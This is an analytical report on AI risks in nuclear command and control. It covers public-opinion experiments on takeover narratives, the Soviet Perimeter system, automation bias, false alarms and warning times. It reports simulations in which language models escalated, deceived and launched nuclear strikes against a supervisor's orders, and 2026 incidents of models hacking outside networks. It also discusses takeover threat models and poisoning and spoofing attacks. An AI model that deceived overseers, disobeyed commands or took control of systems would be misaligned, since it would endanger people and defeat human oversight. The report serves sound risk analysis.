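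*It's the end of the world and they know it* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, particularly violence. Contrary to conventional wisdom, the stories did not reduce trust in politics. Fiction can evidently change political attitudes without having the effect critics expect, so the claim that takeover stories increase support for launch rules needs to be tested separately.

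### Opinions that move with the context

Horowitz's 2016 experiment tested how firmly the public opposes autonomous weapons. Some respondents answered a plain question, and others first read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that opposition is "contextual", and pointed out that people who know little about a subject may not have a settled opinion for a survey to measure.

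Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objected that Horowitz's experiment gave people only reasons to like autonomous weapons. Among respondents who saw no such reasons, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure, similar to the results of Carpenter's earlier survey. Carpenter argued that a balanced experiment would also have described robots that malfunctioned, killed civilians or turned on their masters. Horowitz admitted that no version presented the weapons as worse than the alternatives, and expected that one would have increased opposition.

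The condition Carpenter found missing, a machine that turns on its masters, is the takeover image. Horowitz's expectation about it is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Later work has come closer to testing it. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues told people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China about the risk that the weapons would misidentify targets. People in all four countries responded similarly to this information, although Chinese respondents were more supportive of the weapons overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. But misidentifying a target is a different danger from a machine pursuing its own aims.

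Weakly held opinions also matter for launch rules. If a government told its citizens that only an automated system could guarantee retaliation, a claim made in the 2019 proposal for an American "dead hand", public opposition to machine launch might weaken just when it was needed. That is a reason to write down a rule against machine launch while almost everyone agrees with it.

### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

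*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of displacement. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, warning that AI could bring catastrophe for humanity. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and the fourth read none. To keep the tone consistent, the researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

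If people have a finite pool of worry, the catastrophe headlines should have lowered concern about immediate harms. The table shows how those headlines changed the average ratings. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 predictions and corrected their results for the number of tests, because at the usual 5% threshold three or four predictions would look significant by chance even if none were true.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
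|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42, just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |

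The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised it, as the theory of spreading alarm predicts. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe regardless of which headlines they had read.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. The third experiment, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate more statements, did not replicate this result. Its estimate of +0.11 has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 in either direction, so it is consistent with a fall of up to about 0.2 on the ten-point scale. A simple average of the two estimates is about −0.16. The experiments therefore make a large displacement of concern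 unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. Hoes made a similarly limited claim in a University of Zurich news item, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

The immediate harms that participants rated also differ from the risks that worry critics of the takeover image. Participants rated harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people meet in the news and sometimes at work. The critics worry about risks such as a watch officer trusting a screen too readily, on which few citizens have any opinion. A concern that people barely have might be easier to displace than a familiar one, or there might be no concern to displace. Five headlines are also a weaker exposure than a film, and participants answered straight afterwards, so the experiments can't show what months of such coverage would do.

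Another weakness of ratings as a test of displacement is that a participant can give every risk a nine. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants in the first two experiments to rank outcomes, which forces a choice between them, but their published conclusion relies on the ratings.

### Committee time and research money

Committee time, foundation budgets and the number of specialists who understand both nuclear operations and AI are all limited. Attention to launch authority could therefore displace work on the less visible risks even if everyone involved remained just as worried about them.

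*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes the same distinction. It takes Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument about individuals, but says the argument is still open for agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also suggests that human-like descriptions of AI make speculative dangers more vivid, and calls for research on whether they do.

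Arguing that talk of existential risk diverts institutions from present harms takes more steps than arguing that it makes people worry less about them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the effects that critics attribute to this talk, such as more hype and investment, and examines whether the talk caused each effect and whether the effect would draw effort away from present harms. It offers a simpler account of the investment, in which ChatGPT created interest in AI and the rapid development that followed made people worry about catastrophe. The same surge of interest could explain the timing of the first American launch bill.

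### Automated nuclear threats and a sample of MPs

Two of the most relevant findings about legislators come from *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a study of whether a country could make its nuclear threats more convincing by handing the launch decision to a machine. A leader might be bluffing, since nuclear war would be ruinous for both sides, but a computer programmed to launch would do so regardless.

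Schwartz and Horowitz tested three versions of a scenario on respondents in Britain. The first version said that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. It did not mention nuclear use. In the second, Putin explicitly threatened a nuclear strike if NATO did so. In the third, he added that AI would launch the weapon automatically. Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on 800 members of the public in 2023, on about 1,060 more in 2024 with milder wording, and on 117 British members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024. Members of the public read the first version and one of the other two. The MPs read all three, which gave more precise results from a small group.

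People in the first public sample rated Russia about 12 percentage points more likely to carry out the threat when it was automated than when Putin was in control. They were also more reluctant to cross the line under automation, with 20% strongly opposed compared with 11%. They put the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher when a machine was in charge. The milder wording weakened only the second result, so that reluctance to cross the line was no longer significantly greater under automation.

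| Average answer from MPs | Ambiguous warning | Explicit threat, not automated | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs did not think an automated system significantly more likely to launch by accident. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected people to distrust automation, partly because of its dystopian image in popular culture and partly because of real failures, such as the software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The public did distrust it, although the experiment can't show whether films or crashes were the reason. If the takeover image especially influenced legislators, the MPs should have reacted at least as strongly as the public.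 Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have had more faith in the tests a state would run before activating such a system.

This is the best experimental evidence that legislators do not simply share the public's fear of machines with nuclear weapons. But it comes from 117 people in one country, and seeing the versions side by side may have encouraged them to give similar answers. Schwartz and Horowitz asked about a rival government that chose to automate its threat, not about software that takes control by itself or whether MPs wanted a launch-authority rule.

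The other important finding gives legislators a reason to support such launch rules that doesn't depend on any film. MPs were about nine points less likely to favour crossing the line when the threat was automated, even though they thought Russia hardly more likely to carry it out. They may have been less sure of their estimates for an untried system, or have thought that voters would forgive them for backing down from a machine. Whatever the reason, a government that wanted to coerce its opponents could gain something by automating a launch, which weakens Singer's argument that leaders have no reason to do so. Schwartz and Horowitz call the incentive somewhat limited, advise against such systems, and suggest international agreements to restrict them.

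### From the public to legislators and officers

Experiments on the public are cheap and often a fair guide to how elites behave. Schwartz and Horowitz cite political scientist Joshua Kertzer's 2022 analysis of 162 pairs of experiments on elites and ordinary citizens. The effects did not differ in direction in more than 98% of the pairs, or in size in almost 90%. But other studies have found relatively large gaps between elites and the public on nuclear issues, and the MPs' answers about accidents seem to show another. A public experiment on nuclear launch is therefore a weaker guide to legislators' behavior than Kertzer's averages suggest.

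Officers may also differ from the public, and not always in the expected direction. Carpenter (2013), in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, found that military personnel, veterans and their families opposed these weapons more strongly than the general public did, and that active-duty troops opposed them most. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's experiment on machine advice, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), found that 236 West Point cadets were less prone to automation bias than comparable members of the public.

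Public opinion can influence policy even when legislators don't share it. In experiments on members of the Israeli parliament, which Schwartz and Horowitz also cite, members were more willing to use military force when the public favoured it, because they feared the political consequences of defying voters. A takeover story could likewise influence policy by frightening constituents, even if their representatives aren't frightened.

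Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, compared narratives about AI with expert information. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices and counted who clicked on links or signed up for a webinar. Legislators evidently pay attention to stories, as the critics' account requires, but the expert information attracted just as much interest. Clicks show interest in a subject rather than support for a law, and the stories were about the social, ethical and economic effects of AI, not rogue machines.

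### Parts of the claim that no experiment has tested

Experiments bear on only two parts of the critics' claim, those about cause and displacement. They can't show whether the takeover image is prominent or whether policy concentrates on launch authority.

No published experiment appears to have shown people a takeover story and then measured their support for a launch-authority rule, among the public, legislators or officers. Young and Carpenter came closest, but they studied different weapons and used reminders instead of stories. On displacement, Hoes and Gilardi tested the public's concern about everyday harms from AI. Nobody appears to have tested concern about decision compression, automation bias or information degradation in nuclear systems, and nobody has replicated their design with legislators.

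In a simple version of such an experiment, participants would read a takeover story, an equally vivid account of scenario B, or an article about AI unrelated to war. They would then divide 20 hours of hearings among launch authority, the less visible risks and other AI subjects. The fixed total would force a choice, and the third category would show whether extra time for launch authority came from other subjects, such as copyright. If readers of the takeover story took those hours mainly from the less visible risks, the critics would have direct evidence of displacement. If readers of scenario B shifted just as many hours toward warning systems, the cause would be vividness in general, and a better film might correct the imbalance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a similar design with AI experts, who read either one of several warnings, including a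 vivid near-future scenario, or a magazine article that avoided existential risk.

Finding enough legislators would be the main obstacle. With 60 in each group, chance could produce gaps of up to 18 percentage points, so the experiment might miss even a substantial effect. Schwartz and Horowitz avoided this problem by showing every MP all the versions, but here, people who read a takeover story first would still have it in mind when they read the neutral article. Congressional staff might be better subjects, since there are thousands of them and they draft much of what their members say and sign.

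## How well supported each risk is

The critics assume that machine takeover is less likely, or at least less well documented, than the risks it supposedly draws attention away from. To test this, we can ask whether each risk has occurred in a nuclear system, in other military systems or in experiments, and whether it has changed a national leader's decision. An argument that something could happen is weaker evidence than a record that it did, but it still counts because waiting for a record could mean waiting for a nuclear war.

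### Delegating the launch decision

The Soviet Perimeter system is the closest known approach to scenario A. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the leaders in Moscow. Command missiles would fly over Soviet territory and transmit launch orders to the silos, bypassing every headquarters in between. Accounts differ on what people in the system still had to do.

The strongest claim that the Soviet "Dead Hand" was fully automatic comes from Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes notes of an interview he gave in December 1992. Korobushin said that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the system, and that nobody would need to push a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could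 set it off, he replied that the system was switched off and that the military would activate it only in a crisis.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that other former officials remembered a system that the Soviet Union studied or developed but never deployed. It also describes a semi-automatic version. After sensors detected a nuclear explosion, this version would check for contact with the General Staff and wait between 15 minutes and an hour. If no order to halt arrived, it would give launch authority to duty officers in a bunker, who would then have to fire the command missiles.

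*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) draws on Soviet documents. In the 1980s, officials discussed an automatic mode that they would switch on in a dangerous period and announce to the adversary. Too few leaders supported the idea, and the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, although it is not known how much freedom the officers at the reserve command post had. This is probably the most reliable account, since documents from the time are better evidence than General Korobushin's memory. He may also have been describing what the equipment could do, not how anyone planned to use it.

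The Soviet government therefore considered scenario A seriously and rejected it. But keeping a person in the bunker would not have made Perimeter safe. If the officer there saw that sensors had registered explosions and could not reach Moscow, he would have had little other information and strong reasons to launch. RAND modelled three paths to inadvertent nuclear war: a false early warning, a conventional war near Russia that escalates, and a false signal from the Dead Hand. The false Dead Hand signal could lead to war whether a machine or a junior officer gives the final order.

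Perimeter also had a purpose that complicates the contrast between takeover and decision compression. Former Soviet officers cited by Horowitz and colleagues say the system was meant to reassure Soviet leaders that retaliation was certain, so that they would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning. This would explain why the Soviet Union kept the system secret, even though a secret system cannot deter an enemy.

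Other states could face similar incentives. Horowitz and colleagues expect automation to appeal most to states that doubt their weapons would survive a first strike, and perhaps to regimes that fear a coup and want to rely on very few people. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race to build advanced AI would leave less time for decisions in a crisis and could tempt weaker states that are losing ground. They doubt that every nuclear power would keep its promises of human control.

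These are arguments about motives, and neither work identifies a government that plans to delegate a launch today. States also have strong reasons not to. Automation adds little for a state with secure submarines, and a state that wants to frighten its opponents would have trouble proving it had automated anything, because outsiders can't inspect the software. According to Podvig, Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That target doesn't show how likely such a launch actually was, but it suggests that the engineers who came closest to building a doomsday machine also feared it.

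### Software that takes control

No software is known to have gained control of a nuclear weapon against its owners' wishes. The relevant evidence comes from simulations and from incidents that did not involve nuclear weapons.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two sets of simulations besides the one at King's College London. In the first, from 2024, five language models played national decision-makers. All of them escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In the second, from 2025, researchers tested 12 newer models and found cases of deception and of nuclear strikes that went against a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning ability did not remove the problem. But the experimenters gave the models the option of nuclear strikes, so the results are evidence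 about whether a model would obey orders, not about whether it could obtain a weapon.

The incidents of 2026, in which models under test hacked other organisations, are more worrying in one respect because they happened on real networks. Nobody can now dismiss the takeover image on the grounds that software only does what people tell it to do. A launch would still require several further steps:

P(launch) = P(attempt) × P(access, given an attempt) × P(valid order, given access) × P(crews obey, given a valid order).

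The incidents are a reason to raise the first probability. Cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model breaks into practice networks, are a reason to raise the second, at least for networks that resemble the practice ones. Neither is much evidence about the third or fourth. An intruder can't reach a truly isolated network over the internet and would need another way in, such as a corrupted software update or an unwitting employee. A forged order would then have to pass the launch crews' code check. To estimate the third and fourth probabilities, testers would have to build a realistic copy of the nuclear system, including its people and procedures.

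NC3 systems are also only partly isolated from other networks, and each new connection gives an intruder another possible way in. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that many more networks feed into them or could. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the Pentagon's strategy for connecting its forces includes integrating NC3 with its other command networks.

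An intruder in the warning or intelligence networks could do great damage without launch codes by showing false information to the people who hold the codes (scenario B or C). Better hacking by AI therefore makes the less visible risks more likely too, and probably sooner, because deceiving a president takes fewer steps than forging a valid order and getting crews to obey it.

Rendall and colleagues worry about an AI more capable than any current model, and so much more intelligent than people that they lose control of it altogether. Such a system might manipulate the crews as well as the computers, so today's safeguards and tests can't put a reliable upper limit on the danger. Historical cases can't confirm or refute this argument, which depends on how capable AI becomes and whether its makers can control it.

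### Trusting the machine

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, judged whether pictures of aircraft showed friendly or enemy planes. After five practice rounds, each person had ten rounds with parts of the plane hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, after giving an answer, they received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong.

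Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to be impressed but not enough to see its limits. The results fit this prediction. People with the least background in AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most.

A changed answer is not necessarily a sign of bias, however. Horowitz and Kahn counted changes whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants had also identified only 53% of the planes correctly during practice, which is close to chance, so they had good reason to take advice. When the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, a human analyst persuaded them slightly more often than an algorithm did.

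The later study found that West Point cadets performed this task differently from the public, though Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect military personnel to differ. On the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. Counting only the trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of about 8% and 18%. The cadets had done much better during practice, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as well tested, which is sensible.

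Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct AI advice. They did this in about 45% of trials, though this figure may be too high. The number of trials behind it is close to the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice, so it may include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer and there was nothing to reject. Still, distrust of machines can kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification. Human intervention can also make things worse in tasks that involve no judgement about an enemy. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the computer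 flies that part more safely.

This task was very different from nuclear warning, since the cadets were students earning a small amount of course credit and nobody died if they got it wrong. In a real crisis, checking the machine would take effort that people might not be able to spare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewing an AI system's suggestions were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI favourably. Research that Kahn and colleagues review also found that people failed to catch errors more often when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving the warning software could therefore make its remaining errors harder for people to catch.

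Automation bias has already contributed to deaths. In 2003, at the start of the Iraq War, operators of the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and colleagues report that humans made the final decision in both cases but believed incorrect signals from the automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot crews. Technical faults also contributed, including failures in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. These shootdowns are the clearest evidence that a human in the loop can approve a lethal mistake. The Army has since trained its operators on similar scenarios, so the problem is at least partly fixable.

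Soviet missile officers did better in a less serious incident. In the mid-1970s a malfunction automatically ordered about 30 missile force command centres to go on alert. According to Podvig, only one obeyed, because the others recognised the mistake.

### Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles with the "highest" confidence, while a siren sounded and a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike". Stanislav Petrov reported a false alarm, although he later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He is usually credited with saving the world by refusing to believe his computer.

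Podvig considers the danger exaggerated. The first alarm appears to have gone automatically through the whole chain to the General Staff, which received such alarms fairly regularly, so Petrov could not have stopped it. His later assessment helped others reach the right conclusion, but they would probably have reached it anyway. Even if they had not, Soviet procedure did not call for an immediate launch. The leaders would probably have done no more than issue a preliminary command, which made it technically possible to transmit a launch order later, and then wait for confirmation, usually from nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

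The incident is therefore weak evidence that one person's scepticism is what prevents a computer error from causing nuclear war, but it is better evidence about how to resist automation bias. Petrov's crew could check a second source, a visual picture from the satellites, and it did not confirm the launches. Petrov also knew that the system was new and unreliable, that a surprise attack was unlikely, and that a real one would involve far more than five missiles. A future officer might have none of these advantages if one program combined all the sensors and had been right for years. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the wording on the display also matters, because a screen reading "flash", which is what the satellite had measured, would have encouraged less trust than one reading "missile strike".

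### How much to believe an alert

Petrov's doubts about a surprise attack were sound statistical reasoning. Suppose that a warning system screens 100,000 events, such as test launches, reflected sunlight and sensor faults, and that only one is a real attack. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of harmless events. (These figures are invented.) The expected numbers of alerts are

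real alerts: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

false alerts: 99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100.

The chance that any given alert is real is therefore

0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 0.01, or about 1%.

The system classifies 99.9% of events correctly, but about 99 of every 100 alerts are false. An officer who knew only the first figure could easily believe that an alert almost certainly meant war. This mistake would be dangerous even if the officer had no particular tendency to trust machines.

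A second sensor helps a great deal if it fails for reasons unrelated to the first. With the same error rates, it will confirm about 0.98 of the 0.99 real alerts and 0.1 of the 100 false ones. The chance that an alert from both sensors is real is then 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.1), or about 91%. But if both sensors send their data through one faulty AI program, the second alert may just repeat the first one's mistake.

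The answer also depends on the political situation. If a crisis raised the chance of a real attack to one in 1,000 events, the same single alert would be about 50% likely to be real. Leaders would be right to take it more seriously, but an adversary's ordinary military preparations, or a forged report of them, could raise their estimate for no good reason. An error in scenario C's intelligence summary could therefore make scenario B's false alarm more convincing.

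AI could improve these odds. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect a broken sensor. Cutting the false-alarm rate in the example by 90% would raise the chance that an alert is real from 1% to about 9%, but about ten of every 11 alerts would still be false.

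*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) points out that better software could reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, but with any given system, designers usually have to accept more of one error to reduce the other. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry more about missing a surprise attack than about false alarms, which would favour a more sensitive system. Software that tries to predict a surprise nuclear attack also has no real examples to learn from, so it can flag unusual activity but cannot match it to past nuclear attacks.

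People also cannot easily check how such AI software reached its answer. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) connects this concern with the faulty chip at NORAD. Officers in 1980 could see that the numbers on their screens made no sense, but a fluent AI summary might have hidden this from them.

### Minutes to decide

Published warning times vary partly because they measure different things.

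| Weapon or warning | Approximate time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile, Russia to the United States | 30 minutes | Whole flight |
| Submarine missile fired near the American coast | 15 minutes | Whole flight |
| Hypersonic glide vehicle | Less than 10 minutes | Decision window, in Singer's estimate |
| Soviet satellite warning of an American missile | 30 minutes | Time from detection to impact |
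| Soviet radar confirmation of the same missile | 14 minutes | Time from confirmation to first impact |
| Indian cruise missile, May 2025 | 30 to 45 seconds | Time for Pakistan to judge whether it was nuclear |

The two Soviet figures, which come from Korobushin, help explain the dispute over hypersonic weapons. A glide vehicle doesn't necessarily arrive much sooner than a ballistic missile over the same distance. Its main advantage is that ground radar detects it later, though satellites can still detect the heat of the rocket that launches it. A country that depends on radar could lose most of its warning, so Singer's figure is plausible there. A country with good satellites would get its first warning about as early as before but would wait longer for radar to confirm it. Its bigger loss is this independent check, which makes an alert believable.

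Physics determines a missile's flight time, but governments choose whether to decide on retaliation before it lands. According to Podvig, in the late 1960s the Soviet Union considered launching on warning alone and rejected it in favour of absorbing an attack before retaliating. One Soviet document estimated that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Leaders who believed this estimate did not need to decide within minutes whether to retaliate.

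Korobushin remembered it differently, saying that his main objective was a system that could launch as soon as it detected an attack, and that it would work even if the leaders took more than ten minutes to decide. One account may describe what the equipment allowed and the other what the leaders intended. Russia's current doctrine mentions nuclear use after reliable data on a missile launch, though Podvig thinks this may be partly meant to keep opponents uncertain.

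No leader is confirmed to have made a nuclear decision while a warning system reported incoming missiles. The best-known possible case is from January 1995, when a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to talk to his commanders. But no disinterested source with knowledge of the matter has confirmed this, and Podvig cites evidence that someone demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. In January 1978, a Soviet radar commander, without telling headquarters, ran training data to impress a visiting party official. The data showed a Chinese attack. A higher command post cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and no account of the incident describes the leadership making a decision.

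The shortage of time is therefore well documented, but its effect on a leader's judgement is an inference, though a reasonable one, since people check less when they have less time. The aircraft experiment offers a little support, because people who received AI advice changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds had both tighter time limits and pictures that hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

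Horowitz and colleagues note that automation could also give leaders more time to decide by shortening the steps before and after the decision. Korobushin said that an order took just 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site, which left almost all of the remaining time for the decision. But the same speed leaves fewer opportunities to catch a mistaken or unauthorised order.

Conventional warfare suggests that commanders may use the time AI saves to attack more targets. Before 2026, 20 people in one American unit used the Maven Smart System to do targeting work that had required more than 2,000 in the Iraq War, according to Kahn and colleagues. In the war with Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days, and the United States used this speed to attack thousands of targets in a short period. There was no comparable report of commanders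 using the saved time to deliberate longer. A president facing a nuclear warning has different incentives, since acting sooner brings no obvious benefit if the country's nuclear weapons will survive an attack. The saved minutes would be more useful if procedures reserved them for checking the warning.

### False and corrupted information

The best evidence that bad information can reach leaders through a computer is more than 40 years old. During the Cold War the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a computer program called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for a surprise nuclear missile attack. It compared the two superpowers' strength and was meant to show Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first to keep the United States from gaining decisive superiority.

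Horowitz and colleagues, relying on a 1990 American intelligence review, explain how the program went wrong. Soviet leaders already believed that the United States was seeking the ability to win with a first strike, and intelligence officers tended to send reports that agreed with them. VRYAN turned these reports into numbers that seemed to confirm the leaders' fears, which gave the officers even more reason to send similar reports. Many of the leaders were trained as engineers, which may have made them trust numerical results more. In November 1983, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, the Soviet Union allegedly put some of its forces on higher readiness.

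The fear was real. Vitalii Kataev, who worked in the Communist Party's defence department, took part in the Korobushin interview and recalled that officials regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and organised night shifts to keep someone always on duty. But when the interviewer asked what had caused the fear, Korobushin listed new American missiles, multiple warheads and flying command centres, and did not mention a computer. VRYAN may have strengthened a belief the leaders would have held anyway. Loyal officers corrupted the data without forging anything, by reporting what their superiors expected. A modern AI system trained on such reports could reproduce the same bias.

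Deliberate attacks on AI systems are easier to demonstrate in a laboratory than to find in a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two methods. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the data used to train a system, for example by mislabeling pictures of decoy missile launchers so that a surveillance program later reports the decoys as real. In spoofing, the attacker gives an already trained system an input designed to fool it. Researchers have repeatedly used spoofing to make image-recognition software misidentify pictures with high confidence. There is no public record of either method deceiving a nuclear warning system, though a government that discovered such an attack would have good reasons to keep it secret.

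Fabricated videos spread online during the fighting between India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, in May 2025. In one, a Pakistani military spokesman seemed to admit the loss of aircraft. Fabricated footage also circulated during the war between Israel and Iran the following month. The deception of leaders that Shanahan imagined is still a projection, since there is no public evidence that any of this footage changed a leader's decision about nuclear weapons. A more plausible danger is that a forgery angers the public and makes it harder for a government to back down, because leaders can telephone their own commanders to check a video but ordinary citizens can't.

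The effects of bad information in conventional war are less speculative. A strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi cites it to illustrate the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly verifying the intelligence behind them. The American military was using AI to identify potential targets in that war, but this does not establish how much the software contributed to the error.

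### Likelihood and scale

None of these risks is known to have led a national leader to order the use of nuclear weapons. Short of that, the evidence is stronger for some risks than for others, and it favours the critics. Automation bias has contributed to deaths, and corrupted information reached the Soviet leadership. Warning times are short enough to be dangerous, though nobody has measured their effect on a president. The best historical case of delegated launch is a proposal that Soviet leaders rejected, and an unauthorised takeover of nuclear weapons has no precedent.

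A risk with more precedents isn't necessarily more likely to end in nuclear war. In every known false alarm, people found the error in time, which could mean that the safeguards work well or that everyone has been lucky. There are too few cases to tell. Six of the best-known alarms occurred in January 1978, March 1979, November 1979, June 1980, September 1983 and January 1995. If each had carried the same independent probability *p* of causing a war, the chance of escaping all six would have been (1 − *p*)⁶, which stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 39%. The true probability was surely far lower, given how many checks stood between those alarms and a launch, but that conclusion comes from studying the procedures, not from the absence of war.

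There are no cases of machine takeover to put into such a formula, so any estimate depends on judgements about future technology and the strength of the safeguards. Someone who expects AI to become far more capable than people, and doubts that anyone will control it, can reasonably consider takeover the greater danger. That person would still have reason to support measures against the other risks, because independent sensors, isolated networks and crews who question what their screens show would also make it harder for a hostile machine to start a war by deceiving the people in charge.
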